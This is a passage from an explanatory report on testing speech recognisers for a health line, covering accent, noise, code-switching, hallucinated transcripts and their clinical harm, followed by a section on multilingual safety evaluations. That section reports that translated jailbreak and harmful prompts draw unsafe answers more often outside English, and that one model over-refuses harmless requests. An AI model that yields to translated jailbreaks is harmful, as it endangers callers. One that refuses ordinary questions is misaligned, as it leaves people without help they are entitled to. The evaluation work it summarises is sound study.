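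A comparison within one set of recordings avoids this problem. *MUSCAT* (2026), a collection of scientific conversations in several languages, includes English words that speakers used while speaking their own language. Every recogniser tested did worse on these words than on the rest of the speech. But there were only 54 instances in German and 17 in Turkish, and many of the words are presumably technical terms, which would be harder to recognise in any language.

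The overall WER can also hide errors in the less-used language. *Beyond Word Error Rate* compares eleven systems on speech that mixes English with Yoruba, a West African language. Systems with a lower WER usually made fewer errors on the English words (rank correlation 0.74), but WER was almost uncorrelated with errors on the Yoruba words (−0.10). Two systems had the same WER, 66.2 percent, but one was more accurate on the English words and around the points where speakers switched languages.

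Scoring can also add errors. For *REMORA* (2026), a voice assistant that helps people remember things, the developers tested a speech recogniser on mixed Hindi and English. The recogniser wrote everything in Latin letters, but the reference text had the Hindi in Devanagari script, so correctly recognised Hindi words were counted as errors. The developers therefore report the error rate only as an upper bound.

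### Noise, echo and telephone lines

Testers describe noise by the *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR), which compares the power of the speech with the power of the other sound in the recording:

SNR = 10 log₁₀ (speech power / noise power)

The speech-to-noise ratio is measured in decibels (dB). At 20 dB the speech is a hundred times as powerful as the noise, at 10 dB ten times, and at 0 dB they are equal. The ratio falls as the speaker gets farther from the microphone, because speech weakens as it spreads while the background noise stays the same. In the open, each doubling of the distance lowers the ratio by about 6 dB, so moving a phone from 5 to 40 centimetres away lowers it by about 18 dB.

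For *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), Haq, Rudovic and colleagues at NatWest, a British bank, asked 90 people to record questions about their finances in a quiet place. They then altered the recordings to simulate worse conditions. The speakers and words stay the same, so the differences in this table come from the sound alone. Each figure is an average over several recognisers.

| Condition | WER (percent) |
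|---|---|
| Quiet original | 6.0 |
| Echo | 9.8 |
| Background noise, SNR from 20 to −5 dB | 11.8 |
| Telephone line | 12.9 |
| Other people talking, from 20 to 5 dB | 20.0 |
| Device and line effects combined, with a quieter voice | 28.6 |

The order depends partly on how severe the researchers made each condition. But other voices did more damage than general noise, even though the voices were always at least 5 dB weaker than the speaker and the noise was sometimes stronger. *Factors affecting ASR performance* (Basu, K J and colleagues, 2026) also found, in tests on Hindi, that background speech did the most harm. A television or a relative talking in the room may therefore be a bigger problem for the health line than traffic.

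Estimates of the effect of echo disagree. Researchers describe echo by the time it takes to fade by 60 dB. In *REMORA*, a light echo of 0.35 seconds led to a WER of 10.0 percent, slightly worse than noise at 10 dB (9.3 percent). In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026), a much longer echo of one second had little effect. It raised the WER from 4.7 to 5.0 percent for one version of Qwen3-ASR, a recogniser built around a large language model, and from 7.8 to 8.4 percent for the large Whisper. Noise at 0 dB raised the same two rates to 7.4 and 12.1 percent. The operator therefore can't assume that the effect of echo measured on one recogniser applies to another.

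A telephone line adds noise and also changes the speech itself. Traditional lines carry almost nothing above 3,400 hertz, which removes much of the difference between "s" and "f". *TeleASR-Amharic* (2026) cites evidence that speech recognisers do substantially worse when the frequency range in use differs from the range in training. *Itgan at NADI 2026 shared task* (2026) analyses Arabic telephone-quality recordings in which 43 percent of the frequency bands that Whisper measures were empty.

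Mobile networks remove high frequencies and compress the sound. Basu and colleagues tested these effects separately. When they only removed the high frequencies, accuracy stayed close to that on the original recordings. When they also applied the compression used by old 2G networks, accuracy clearly fell. This suggests that compression lowers accuracy more than the missing frequencies do, although Basu and colleagues emphasize the missing frequencies more. Two programs that reconstruct those frequencies raised the word error rate (WER), even though people thought the result sounded better.

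The vendor tested the health line's software on real calls, so the first region's figures already include the effects of the telephone. The operator only has to check whether connections are worse in the second region. If the vendor had tested on studio recordings, the operator would also have to allow for the effects of the telephone itself.

### Reading, talking and one-word answers

McGuire (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, used the L2-ARCTIC recordings to compare read and unscripted speech from the same accent groups. The study measured the *match error rate*, which is the number of errors divided by the errors plus the correct words, and so cannot exceed 100 percent. Whisper's rate rose from 5.4 percent on read sentences to 9.0 percent on unscripted speech, while Rev AI's fell from 8.6 to 6.3 percent. An operator who chose between them based on read sentences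 would have picked Whisper, which did worse on unscripted speech.

Hesitations may explain part of this reversal. Unscripted speech contains many, and if the reference text includes every "um", each one the recogniser leaves out counts as an error. The speaker's first language made a significant difference only in the read sentences. That fits the Dutch study in which the gap between native and non-native speakers was wider for read speech, but with 22 unscripted recordings, the test could easily have missed a real difference in unscripted speech.

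Callers to a health line often answer a question in a word or two, which gives the decoder little context. Recognisers had WERs of 34 to 68 percent on the single-word answers in *CARB* (2026), a test set for accents and ambiguous words. Basu and colleagues also found higher error rates for very short utterances in five Indian languages. Supplying context generally reduced the WER in *CARB* by 2 to 8 percent, but it also made the recognisers more likely to write the expected answer when the speaker had said something else. If a caller who should take fifteen milligrams says she took fifty, a recogniser that writes "fifteen" would hide a mistake the nurse needs to notice.

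### Whether accent and noise add or multiply

In an invented example, a recogniser has a WER of 5 percent for standard speakers in quiet, 10 percent for accented speakers in quiet, and 8 percent for standard speakers in noise. If the effects of accent and noise add, noise raises the WER for accented speakers by the same 3 points, to 13 percent. If the effects multiply, noise raises it by the same 60 percent, to 16 percent.

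Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *InterBias-SV*, give a formula for comparing the observed result with the additive prediction. With E for the error rate, the *interaction* is

E(accent and noise) − [E(accent) + E(noise) − E(neither)]

If noise raises word error rate (WER) from 10 to 16 percent for accented speakers and from 5 to 8 percent for other speakers, the increase is 3 percentage points larger for accented speakers, which is an interaction between accent and noise. Measured as a ratio, there is no interaction, because WER rises by 60 percent in both groups. Whether noise affects accented speakers more can therefore depend on whether the effect is measured in points or as a ratio.

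In one experiment, the effects of speaker group and playback speed came close to multiplying. *PAREDA* (2026), a collection of discussions between language-technology researchers, includes a test of OpenAI's Whisper service on recordings played at one and a half times their normal speed. The faster playback raised the word error rate from about 18 percent to 26 percent for Australian speakers and from 10 percent to 15 percent for Indian speakers. The increase was larger for the Australians in percentage points (8 against 5), but both rates rose by roughly half.

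Ginjala and colleagues tested nine recognisers under twelve kinds and levels of disturbance, and their results fit neither rule. With noise at 10 dB, the Qwen3-ASR model's WER rose from 7.8 to 11.3 percent for Indian-accented speakers but fell from 4.6 to 3.9 percent for Canadians. The small Canadian improvement is probably chance, but both rules would have predicted hardly any change for the Indian-accented speakers. This model had the most even results across accents in quiet recordings, so a model that performs evenly in quiet may not do so in noise.

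The researchers also inserted pauses that lasted three-quarters as long as the recording. With the large Whisper model, the word error rate (WER) rose from 7.7 to 30.4 percent for speakers from England but fell from 19.2 to 14.5 percent for Indian-accented speakers. Whisper had already been inventing text for many of the Indian-accented recordings, and the pauses apparently interrupted this. Similar pauses can occur in real calls, such as when a caller puts the phone down to look for a medicine packet.

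Very poor sound can make groups look more equal. When Ginjala and colleagues blanked out 30 percent of the audio, the ratio of the worst-served ethnic group's word error rate to the best-served group's fell for all nine recognisers. But this ratio can fall even when errors rise sharply for every group and the gap between groups widens. If two groups' error rates rise from 5 and 10 percent to 40 and 50 percent (invented figures), the ratio falls from 2 to 1.25, but the gap doubles from 5 to 10 points.

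The effect of accent can also depend on how the software runs. Haq and colleagues tested another Qwen3-ASR set-up on whole recordings and then on one-second chunks, to imitate live transcription. Chunking raised the WER for Scottish speakers from 11.4 to 22.2 percent, but added only between 1 and 3 points for the other three accent groups. A vendor's results on complete recordings may therefore not hold for a nurse who reads the transcript during the call.

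Averages can hide such cases. In one experiment, Kamel and colleagues combined emotional speech with noise to test software that checks a speaker's identity by voice. For systems trained to tell speakers apart, the interaction averaged only 0.9 points but ranged from −5.9 to +13.9 in individual settings. They could not confirm that the recordings matched across conditions, so some of the spread may come from differences between recordings. They still advise testing the combined condition rather than calculating its effect from the separate ones.

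### When the recordings differ as well as the speakers

Most published comparisons use existing speech collections, which differ in many ways besides the speakers. Saha, Bao and Patwari (2026), in *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, warn that these differences may affect performance more than the speakers' demographics do. They tested two systems that transcribe speech into phonemes (the sound units of a language) instead of words. In a collection of African American speech, speakers under 20 had clearly higher error rates than those in their twenties or older. Age made little difference in a collection of voice commands and had no significant effect in a collection of conversations in many accents. They therefore compare groups only within a collection.

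Averages for whole populations can also hide the effect of noise. *Itgan at NADI 2026 shared task* covers Arabic dialects from eight countries and splits each country's recordings at the median SNR. The noisier half had a WER 8.6 points higher, and the pattern held in all eight countries. Comparing only the country averages would have shown almost nothing about noise, because the average SNRs were all between 21 and 30 dB while the WERs differed by as much as 39 points.

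Researchers can try to remove the effect of recording quality statistically. They estimate each recording's SNR, calculate the WER they would expect from SNR alone, and compare groups on the error that remains. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) applies this method to the Fair-Speech voice commands. The differences between ethnic groups remained in all 34 tests, and the ratio between the worst-served and best-served groups grew by 15 percent on average. In the study of YouTube's Spanish captions, the differences between countries were no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for loudness. Adjustment can therefore widen or narrow a gap, and it removes only the effects of what the researchers measured, so adjusting for SNR can leave the effects of echo in place.

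Herron and colleagues take a simpler approach and discard recordings below 10 dB before they compare groups, which again leaves out the callers who are hardest to hear.

### A two-by-two test

The operator can separate the effects of second-language speech and connection quality by testing first-language and second-language speakers on both good and bad connections. This table shows invented word error rates (WERs), in percent, for each combination.

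| | Indoors, good connection | In the street, weak mobile signal |
|---|---|---|
| **First-language speakers** | 8 | 12 |
| **Second-language speakers** | 13 | 21 |

Her original gap was the difference between the top left and bottom right cells, because the first-language callers mostly phoned from indoors and the second-language callers from the street. The other two cells let her break down the 13-point gap. On a good connection, second-language speakers have a WER 5 points higher than first-language speakers. A bad connection adds 4 points for first-language speakers. The remaining 4 points are the interaction between the two effects. A better connection would bring the second-language speakers down from 21 to 13 percent, which she could not have known from the original comparison.

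She should use the same speakers in both conditions so that differences between people cancel out. She could ask volunteers to make the same call twice, or alter clean recordings to simulate a bad line, as Haq and colleagues did. Simulation is cheaper and keeps the words identical, but it does not reproduce how people raise their voices and change their speech in a noisy street.

She has to compare different people, since nobody is both a first-language and a second-language speaker of English, but she can give both groups the same task, phones and locations, and choose volunteers of similar ages. She also needs enough speakers in each group, as in any accent comparison. Kamel and colleagues add that testers must measure all four cells. If she left out first-language speakers in the street and assumed that their WER was still 8 percent, she would count the errors that a bad connection causes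 for any speaker as part of the interaction.

The interaction is harder to estimate than either separate effect because it combines the uncertainty of all four cells. If each WER has a standard error of 2 points and the cells are independent, the standard error is 2.8 points (√2 × 2) for the difference between two cells and 4 points (√4 × 2) for the interaction. The 4-point interaction in the table could then easily be due to chance. Using the same speakers in both conditions reduces this uncertainty, often considerably.

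The same design can separate accent from code-switching. Bilingual volunteers make the same request once in English only and once in the mix of languages they would use at home, on both kinds of connection. Their accent hardly changes, so a higher WER on the mixed version comes mainly from the switching. They could also read a request aloud and then make it in their own words, to measure the effect of speaking style.

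Testing everything together soon requires many cells, because each additional two-way comparison doubles the number. Language group, connection, code-switching and speaking style would require up to sixteen. The operator should start with the two factors that differ most between the regions, which she can identify by listening to some of the hundred calls.

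## Working out how much harm transcription errors cause

The operator can use a two-by-two test to find where the extra word errors come from. But her safety claim sets a limit on critical errors, and a missing "um" raises the word error rate (WER) as much as a missing "not".

A recogniser can get a lower WER by transcribing more fillers, such as "um". In *Beyond WER*, Husain, Pandey and Singh (2026) tested recognisers on conversational English from learners in India, Indonesia and Latin America. On the Indian recordings, Qwen3-Omni, a model that handles sound as well as text, had a WER of 7.1 percent, compared with 9.6 percent for Whisper. But Qwen3-Omni missed slightly more of the names speakers mentioned (23 percent, compared with 21). Part of its lower WER probably comes from fillers, since it transcribed 91 percent of them and Whisper only 2 percent.

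The WER is also a poor guide to how critical errors differ between populations. This table gives the WER and the share of names missed, both in percent, for three of the recognisers.

| Recogniser | Measure | India | Indonesia | Latin America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Parakeet** | WER | 13 | 18 | 21 |
| | Names missed | 46 | 45 | 46 |
| **Whisper** | WER | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| | Names missed | 21 | 21 | 23 |
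| **Universal-3-Pro** | WER | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| | Names missed | 21 | 19 | 21 |

Each recogniser's word error rate is more than 60 percent higher for Latin America than for India, while the share of names it misses is almost the same. Speakers in the three regions mentioned different names, which may hide a real difference. The scoring was also strict, counting "agatha cristee" as a miss although a reader would know who it was. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote most of the reference transcripts. But names of medicines and streets matter a great deal to a health line, and these recognisers got names wrong far more often than the average word.

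In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) asked two eye doctors to judge errors in transcripts of 298 things patients had said, some in real calls after cataract surgery and some in mock consultations with a general practitioner. Each transcript contained at least one error. The doctors rated whether reading only the transcript would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition and, if so, whether the clinical impact was minimal or significant.

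The rank correlation between the word error rate (WER) and the eye doctors' ratings of clinical impact was only 0.21. In one mock consultation, the doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing whether her lips were swelling or her throat was closing up. She began her answer with "Not throat", and the software wrote "not so". The WER was 12 percent, but the eye doctors rated the impact as significant. In another case, the software changed "been feeling fine actually" to "it's sitting fine actually", which gave a WER of 33 percent and had no clinical impact.

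The correlation would be higher if the sample had included perfect transcripts, which have no errors and do no harm. Even so, somebody has to read the errors to find out which ones matter, and readers disagree; the two doctors gave the same rating in 79 percent of cases before discussing them. The doctors' instructions also treated a wrong address as irrelevant to the patient's condition, so an operator who dispatches ambulances would have to change the scale before using it. Ellis and colleagues did not compare accents, so their results don't show whether second-language speakers' word errors are more or less likely to be critical.

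### From a misheard word to harm

Suppose a caller says "fifteen" and the software writes "fifty". The error causes harm only if several other things also happen, and each may be more likely in one population than in another.

1. **The software gets a word wrong.** Accents, code-switching and bad connections all affect how often this happens.
2. **The word is critical.** Callers who take several medicines say more doses. In a region where many streets have names from another language, more addresses will be hard to transcribe.
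3. **Nobody catches the error.** A nurse may notice that fifty milligrams is an odd dose, or read it back to the caller. This works less well if she finds the caller hard to understand, or if the caller says yes to a question he hasn't followed.
4. **The error injures someone.** A wrong dose may be harmless, or a pharmacist may correct it later. A caller who lives alone has fewer people around to notice that something is wrong.

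The chance of harm is the product of three probabilities:

P(harm) = P(critical error) × P(nobody catches it, given a critical error) × P(injury, given an uncaught error)

Moderate differences at each step can therefore multiply into a large one.

### A message with four critical words

The following figures are invented. A caller leaves a message with four critical words, such as a medicine, a number, a unit and a street. The WER is 5 percent for first-language callers and 15 percent for second-language callers. Assume for now that critical words go wrong as often as other words, and that an error in one word makes an error in the next no more likely. With *e* for the WER, the chance of at least one critical error is

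1 − (1 − e)⁴

By this calculation, 18.5 percent of messages from first-language callers and 47.8 percent from second-language callers contain errors. If staff catch 90 percent of the messages with errors, 1.9 percent of the first group's messages and 4.8 percent of the second's still have an uncaught error. But staff may catch only 70 percent when the caller is a second-language speaker, which would leave uncaught errors in 14.3 percent of those callers' messages.

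| | WER | At least one critical error | Staff catch | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First-language callers** | 5% | 18.5% | 90% | 1.9% |
| **Second-language callers, equally good checking** | 15% | 47.8% | 90% | 4.8% |
| **Second-language callers, weaker checking** | 15% | 47.8% | 70% | 14.3% |

The three rates are roughly 2, 5 and 14 percent. They apply only to messages with four critical words, so they are higher than the vendor's test rates of 1 and 3 percent, which cover all calls.

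A threefold gap in WER has become a more than sevenfold gap in how often staff miss a message with a critical error. The higher WER makes such messages only 2.6 times as common, because a message with two errors counts once. The rest of the gap arises because staff miss 30 percent of the faulty messages instead of 10 percent. An operator who compares only WERs would overlook this second, larger factor, which may also be easier to change, for example by having nurses read back every dose.

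The results depend on the assumptions. If critical words are mistranscribed twice as often as other words, the rates in the top and bottom rows rise to 3.4 and 22.8 percent. Husain and colleagues found roughly that ratio for names with Whisper on the Indian recordings.

Errors may also cluster, so that a message tends to be either clean or full of mistakes. In the extreme case, the software gets all four critical words right or all four wrong. The chance of a faulty message then equals the WER, 5 or 15 percent. The uncaught rates fall to 0.5, 1.5 and 4.5 percent, but the gap between the top and bottom rows widens to ninefold.

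In a less extreme case, the software transcribes four in five second-language callers as accurately as first-language callers, with a WER of 5 percent, but has a WER of 55 percent for the rest. The average WER for second-language callers is still 15 percent. The chance of a critical error is 34 percent across all second-language callers, but 96 percent for the badly transcribed fifth. If staff catch 70 percent of these errors, nearly three in ten messages from that fifth still go through with an error. The same people face that risk every time they call.

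Clustering can also change how many errors staff catch. A nurse may listen to the recording if several errors make the transcript look like nonsense, but she is unlikely to notice a single wrong number in an otherwise perfect sentence.

### Emergency calls in Caribbean English

WERs can be much higher than 15 percent. *TRIDENT* (Galbraith, Sutherland and Morgan, 2025) cites tests by Madden and colleagues on Jamaican Patois, an English-based creole. The large version of Whisper had a WER of 89 percent. A smaller version had a WER of 30 percent after *fine-tuning*, or further training, on recordings of Patois. Even at 30 percent, a message with four critical words has a 76 percent chance of at least one critical error if errors are independent.

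Many Jamaicans can speak both Patois and standard English, and much of what they say lies between the two. Galbraith and colleagues argue that callers move towards Patois in an emergency, because suppressing one variety to keep using the other takes mental effort, and acute stress leaves less capacity for it. If so, a test with calm volunteers would underestimate the error rate in the calls that matter most, even if the volunteers came from the right population.

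Galbraith and colleagues have not tested this on real emergency calls. They cite a related result in which software that recognises emotions from the voice was right 63 percent of the time on a standard research collection but only 46 percent on real emergency calls.

TRIDENT is their design for an emergency line that has to cope with bad transcripts. It mainly tries to help staff catch errors. The software calculates a confidence score for each utterance from the probabilities that the decoder gave to the *N* pieces of text it wrote:

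confidence = exp[(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N]

When a transcript scores below 0.7, the dispatcher knows to listen to the recording instead of trusting the text. If the caller also sounds distressed, the call moves to the front of the queue. This treats a poor transcript as a possible sign of an emergency.

The average can hide one doubtful word. Suppose, in an invented example, that the decoder writes ten pieces of text and gives nine of them a probability of 0.98, but gives the number in a dose only 0.3. The confidence is 0.87, well above the threshold, despite the low probability of the word that matters most. Scoring numbers, medicines and addresses separately would avoid this. But no such score helps when the decoder gives a wrong word a high probability, as it may when a Newcastle speaker's accent leads it to transcribe "like" as "lake".

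### Sentences that nobody spoke

When a recording contains no speech, the decoder has little to use except its learned patterns of text, and it may still produce a fluent sentence. Researchers call this *hallucination*.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings of 437 people through OpenAI's Whisper service in April and May 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Text that Whisper invents usually differs from one run to the next, so the researchers looked for recordings with two clearly different transcripts and more transcribed words than spoken ones, then checked these by hand.

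The researchers found invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4 percent. The rate was 1.7 percent for speakers with aphasia and 1.2 percent for those without it. The method misses invented text that was the same both times, so the true rates are probably higher. The researchers judged 38 percent of the invented passages harmful because they described violence, contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses, or imitated an authority such as a newscaster. For example, after a speaker mentioned a rescuer arriving, Whisper added a worker "who sustained critical shock".

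Invented sentences may be especially hard to catch. Koenecke and colleagues point out that a reader can work out that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins", whereas nothing in an invented sentence suggests what the speaker said. They did not test this on readers, but it gives the operator a reason to expect readers to catch few of these errors.

Pauses are one likely cause of invented text. Silence or background noise made up 41 percent of the recordings from speakers with aphasia and 15 percent of the others, and transcripts were more likely to contain invented text when that share was larger. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that second-language speakers, who may also hesitate more, could face the same problem. Their estimate is too imprecise to confirm this, since the odds of invented text were 0.8 times as high for first-language speakers as for second-language speakers, with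 a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.1 to 6.

Ginjala and colleagues provide better evidence on accents. Whisper large-v3 added extra words equal to 9.6 percent of the words spoken on Indian-accented recordings, compared with 1.0 percent on US recordings and 0.5 percent on Canadian ones. Whisper medium added only 1.5 percent on the Indian-accented recordings, so an operator who switched to the larger model would have increased this type of error for these speakers. Five newer recognisers that use a large language model as their decoder all stayed below 3.1 percent.

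Some of these extra words are more dangerous than others. In 43 percent of cases Whisper was repeating itself, as in "the 1st day of the 1st day of". A nurse would spot the error at once. Another 48 percent were mostly small grammatical words. Only 9 percent were invented content, such as "go and see what happens" for "grow sea monkeys". The repetitions also show that errors cluster, since one loop can put dozens of extra words in a single transcript.

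#### Have newer systems stopped inventing text?

In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 recordings through Whisper again and found invented text in only 12. Chance can't explain most of this drop, because 125 of the recordings had produced invented text in both earlier runs. They found no comparable inventions when they ran the recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies. That comparison favours the competitors, because the researchers had chosen recordings on which Whisper had failed.

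Speech recognisers can write text for recordings that contain no speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 did this for 87 percent of such recordings. Adjusting the encoder's activations reduced the rate to 27 percent, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three more recent recognisers wrote text for 25 to 29 percent of recordings that contained only noise.

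Invented text is much rarer when someone is speaking, but how rare depends on the language. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) compares six recent recognisers. Qwen3-ASR invented text in about one in 7,000 English samples but one in 290 code-switched samples, where speakers mix languages. For all six, the rate on code-switched speech was more than 20 times the rate on English. A vendor could test such a recogniser on 2,000 English calls, find no invented text, and learn almost nothing about how often it invents text when callers mix languages.

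The operator can reduce the risk by removing silent stretches from a call before the recogniser processes it, but this does not stop it from inventing words while someone is speaking. She also can't assume she is safe just because her vendor doesn't use Whisper. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers have trained other recognisers on Whisper's transcripts, which can pass on its faults.

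### Harm without a transcription error

Some software scores the recording itself, so accents can affect the result even when every word in the transcript is right. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, November 2026) reports on a University of Washington study of AI scoring in interviews and tests. Models from Google and OpenAI gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, although everyone read the same script. The gap therefore can't come from what people said, but it could come from differences in pace and fluency, which there may be reason to score in an English test but usually not in a job interview.

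Other tests of models that take speech as input had mixed results. *VIBE* (2026) measures how much models' answers change with the speaker's accent. The models whose answers changed most on one collection of recordings also tended to change most on a second (rank correlation 0.76). On the second collection, the effect was about four times as large when the models gave advice as when they reviewed job candidates. But in *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), accent had only small effects on the quality of the replies, and most were not statistically significant. Its human evaluation had only 18 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect. One model, LFM2-Audio, varied more than the others and was most helpful to Southern British speakers and least helpful to Eastern European ones.

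Companies already score speech automatically. In Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025), Koenecke says many of the hundred largest US companies use HireVue, which transcribes and scores job applicants' recorded answers. HireVue told Axios it evaluates candidates only on job-related skills, not on race or background.

The health line would face this problem if its vendor added a feature that ranked waiting callers by how urgent they sounded. TRIDENT includes a similar feature. If the feature rated callers with some accents as calmer, they would wait longer for an ambulance, but neither the WER nor the rate of critical errors would change. To detect this, the operator would have to compare waiting times across accents for equally urgent calls.

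### The work that falls on users

Having to change how they speak also burdens people. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 people from four US dialect communities: mostly Black speakers in Atlanta, Black and French Creole speakers on the Gulf Coast, Caribbean and Hispanic speakers in Miami Beach, and Native Americans in Tucson. When voice technology fails to understand them, 83 percent repeat themselves and 50 percent stop using it. In the three places where the survey covered volume and speed, 73 percent speak louder and 71 percent slow down.

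Some participants blamed themselves even though they thought the software was at fault. One said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." Another described putting on a "white voice" for Siri.

The survey had no comparison group of mainstream speakers, who also repeat themselves when a voice assistant gets something wrong, so it cannot show how much of this burden is due to dialect. The participants were also mostly describing devices they talk to directly. Callers to the health line talk to a nurse and may not know software is transcribing them, so they would notice its errors mainly when asked to repeat themselves.

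These reactions can distort the operator's figures. If callers slow down and speak more carefully, the WER falls because of their extra effort. If they give up, their calls may drop out of the data. In an invented example, 143 of 1,000 messages from second-language callers would have ended with an uncaught error, but 100 of those 143 callers hang up first because the nurse keeps asking them to repeat themselves. The recorded rate falls from 14.3 percent to 4.8 percent (43 of 900), even though 100 people have gone without help.

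## Checking whether refusals and graders hold in other languages and in speech

A system can recognize a caller's words correctly and still respond badly. Suppose the health line adds a language-model assistant that answers questions about medicines when all the nurses are busy. It should decline to answer some questions, such as how to get a prescription medicine without a prescription. The vendor has tested these refusals in English, and the operator wants to know whether the assistant will also decline when a caller asks in Vietnamese.

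Developers use large sets of example requests and human judgments to teach models to refuse. These sets exist mainly for English and a few other widely used languages. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that refusals learned in English do not transfer reliably to other languages.

### A joint test in ten languages

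*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of this by public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They used Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, two *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. The test had four steps.

1. The testers took 699 English prompts. Of these, 251 were *jailbreaking* attempts, which try to get round a model's instructions, and 148 concerned privacy. There were 100 each on violent crime, non-violent crime and violations of intellectual property.
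2. People and translation software put the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, and native speakers checked the results. This produced more than 6,000 new prompts.
3. Both models answered, and a third model graded each answer as acceptable or not.
4. People then graded the answers too, and their verdict counted wherever they disagreed with the model.

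On average, 85.1 percent of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7 percent of the other's. The report does not show which model got which score. In every language, each model stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of its English result. Results also fell short of English in languages with plenty of training data, such as Mandarin and Japanese.

Both models did worst on jailbreaking, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave an acceptable answer only about half the time. The two models were up to 31 percentage points apart in Kiswahili, so the choice of model could matter more than the language.

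On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages, with acceptability about 8 percent below the best other language for one model and 14 percent below for the other. Vij and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. Perhaps the reason is that a model gives more usable detail in the language it writes best. An operator cannot assume that a model is safest in English for every type of harm.

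The testers chose many of the prompts to provoke bad answers, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary users would get one. The percentages also come from a single run in each language, with few human graders, and both models date from 2024.

### No failures in English

A smaller experiment shows how a model can appear safe when tested in English but not in other languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. Software translated the requests into five other languages, and Llama Guard, another small Meta model, graded the answers. Some of the requests come with a passage of background text, and HarmBench calls these contextual. The table gives the number of unsafe answers.

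| Language | Standard requests (50) | Contextual requests (25) | All (75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The five languages together had 35 unsafe answers in 375, or 9.3 percent, against none in 75 for English. Gaikwad calculates that chance would produce such a difference about once in 800 experiments. That overstates the evidence a little, since the 375 prompts are really 75 requests asked five times. But even Tagalog's 5 against 0, taken alone, would arise by chance only about 3 percent of the time. (A clean result on 75 prompts doesn't mean that the English failure rate is zero, as it could easily be a few percent.)

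The main doubt is therefore about the translations and grades, rather than chance, because software produced both. No speaker of Yoruba, for example, checked the six contextual answers that Llama Guard marked as unsafe. Gaikwad partly checked the translations by keeping only prompts on which two translation programs broadly agreed, and this changed no language's rate by more than 2.4 points, but made no similar check on the grader. Gaikwad calls the experiment an existence proof, which is about right, because it shows that a gap can exist but not how large it is.

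*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) supports the result. The study tested the same Llama model in eleven languages, with different prompts and a different translator, and the model again refused too few harmful requests outside English. Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model of similar size, instead refused too many harmless requests in all eleven languages. That is also a failure for a health line, because a caller with an ordinary question about her tablets would get no answer.

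A model can also look safe because it can't do what was asked. Gaikwad left out another 25 requests, which asked for copyrighted text. Llama reproduced English song lyrics on request but not Yoruba ones, because it could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics. Apparent refusals that come from inability may disappear when the vendor installs a better model.

### What developers report about newer models

The models discussed so far are all small or old, and recent ones refuse harmful requests much more consistently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, covers 16 types of harm in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. When developers connected to the model directly and added no instructions, 94.67 percent of its answers to harmful requests were harmless. On Anthropic's website, where the company adds safety instructions, the figure was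 99.53 percent. The model refused none of the harmless requests in the first setting and 0.34 percent in the second.

These rates pool the seven languages, so the rate in one language could be much worse than the pooled rate. Suppose each language had the same number of prompts. A pooled rate of 94.67 percent could then mean 97 percent in six languages and 81 percent in the seventh. On the website, only 0.47 percent of answers failed, so even if every failure occurred in one language, that language's failure rate would be 7 × 0.47, or 3.3 percent. A very good pooled result therefore sets a useful limit on the failure rate in each of the seven languages, but not in Vietnamese, which is not one of them.

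The vendor of the health line's assistant would connect to the model directly, not through Anthropic's website, and would write different instructions, so the operator cannot use the 99.53 percent figure. She would need results for the assistant with those instructions, in each language her callers speak.

Developers sometimes report results for a single population. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives separate scores for users under 18 in six areas, including self-harm and eating disorders, because the company applies stricter rules to these users. The prompts were chosen to be difficult, so the scores do not estimate how often teenagers get a bad answer.

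### When the grader misjudges a language

When a test produces thousands of answers, another language model usually decides whether each one is unsafe. A grader that works well in English may work badly in another language. In the joint exercise, the model grader and the human graders disagreed on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages.

| Language | Answers on which model and people disagreed (percent) |
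|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9 |
| Telugu | 15.0 |
| Mandarin | 10.6 |
| Farsi | 8.9 |
| French | 8.3 |
| Korean | 6.7 |

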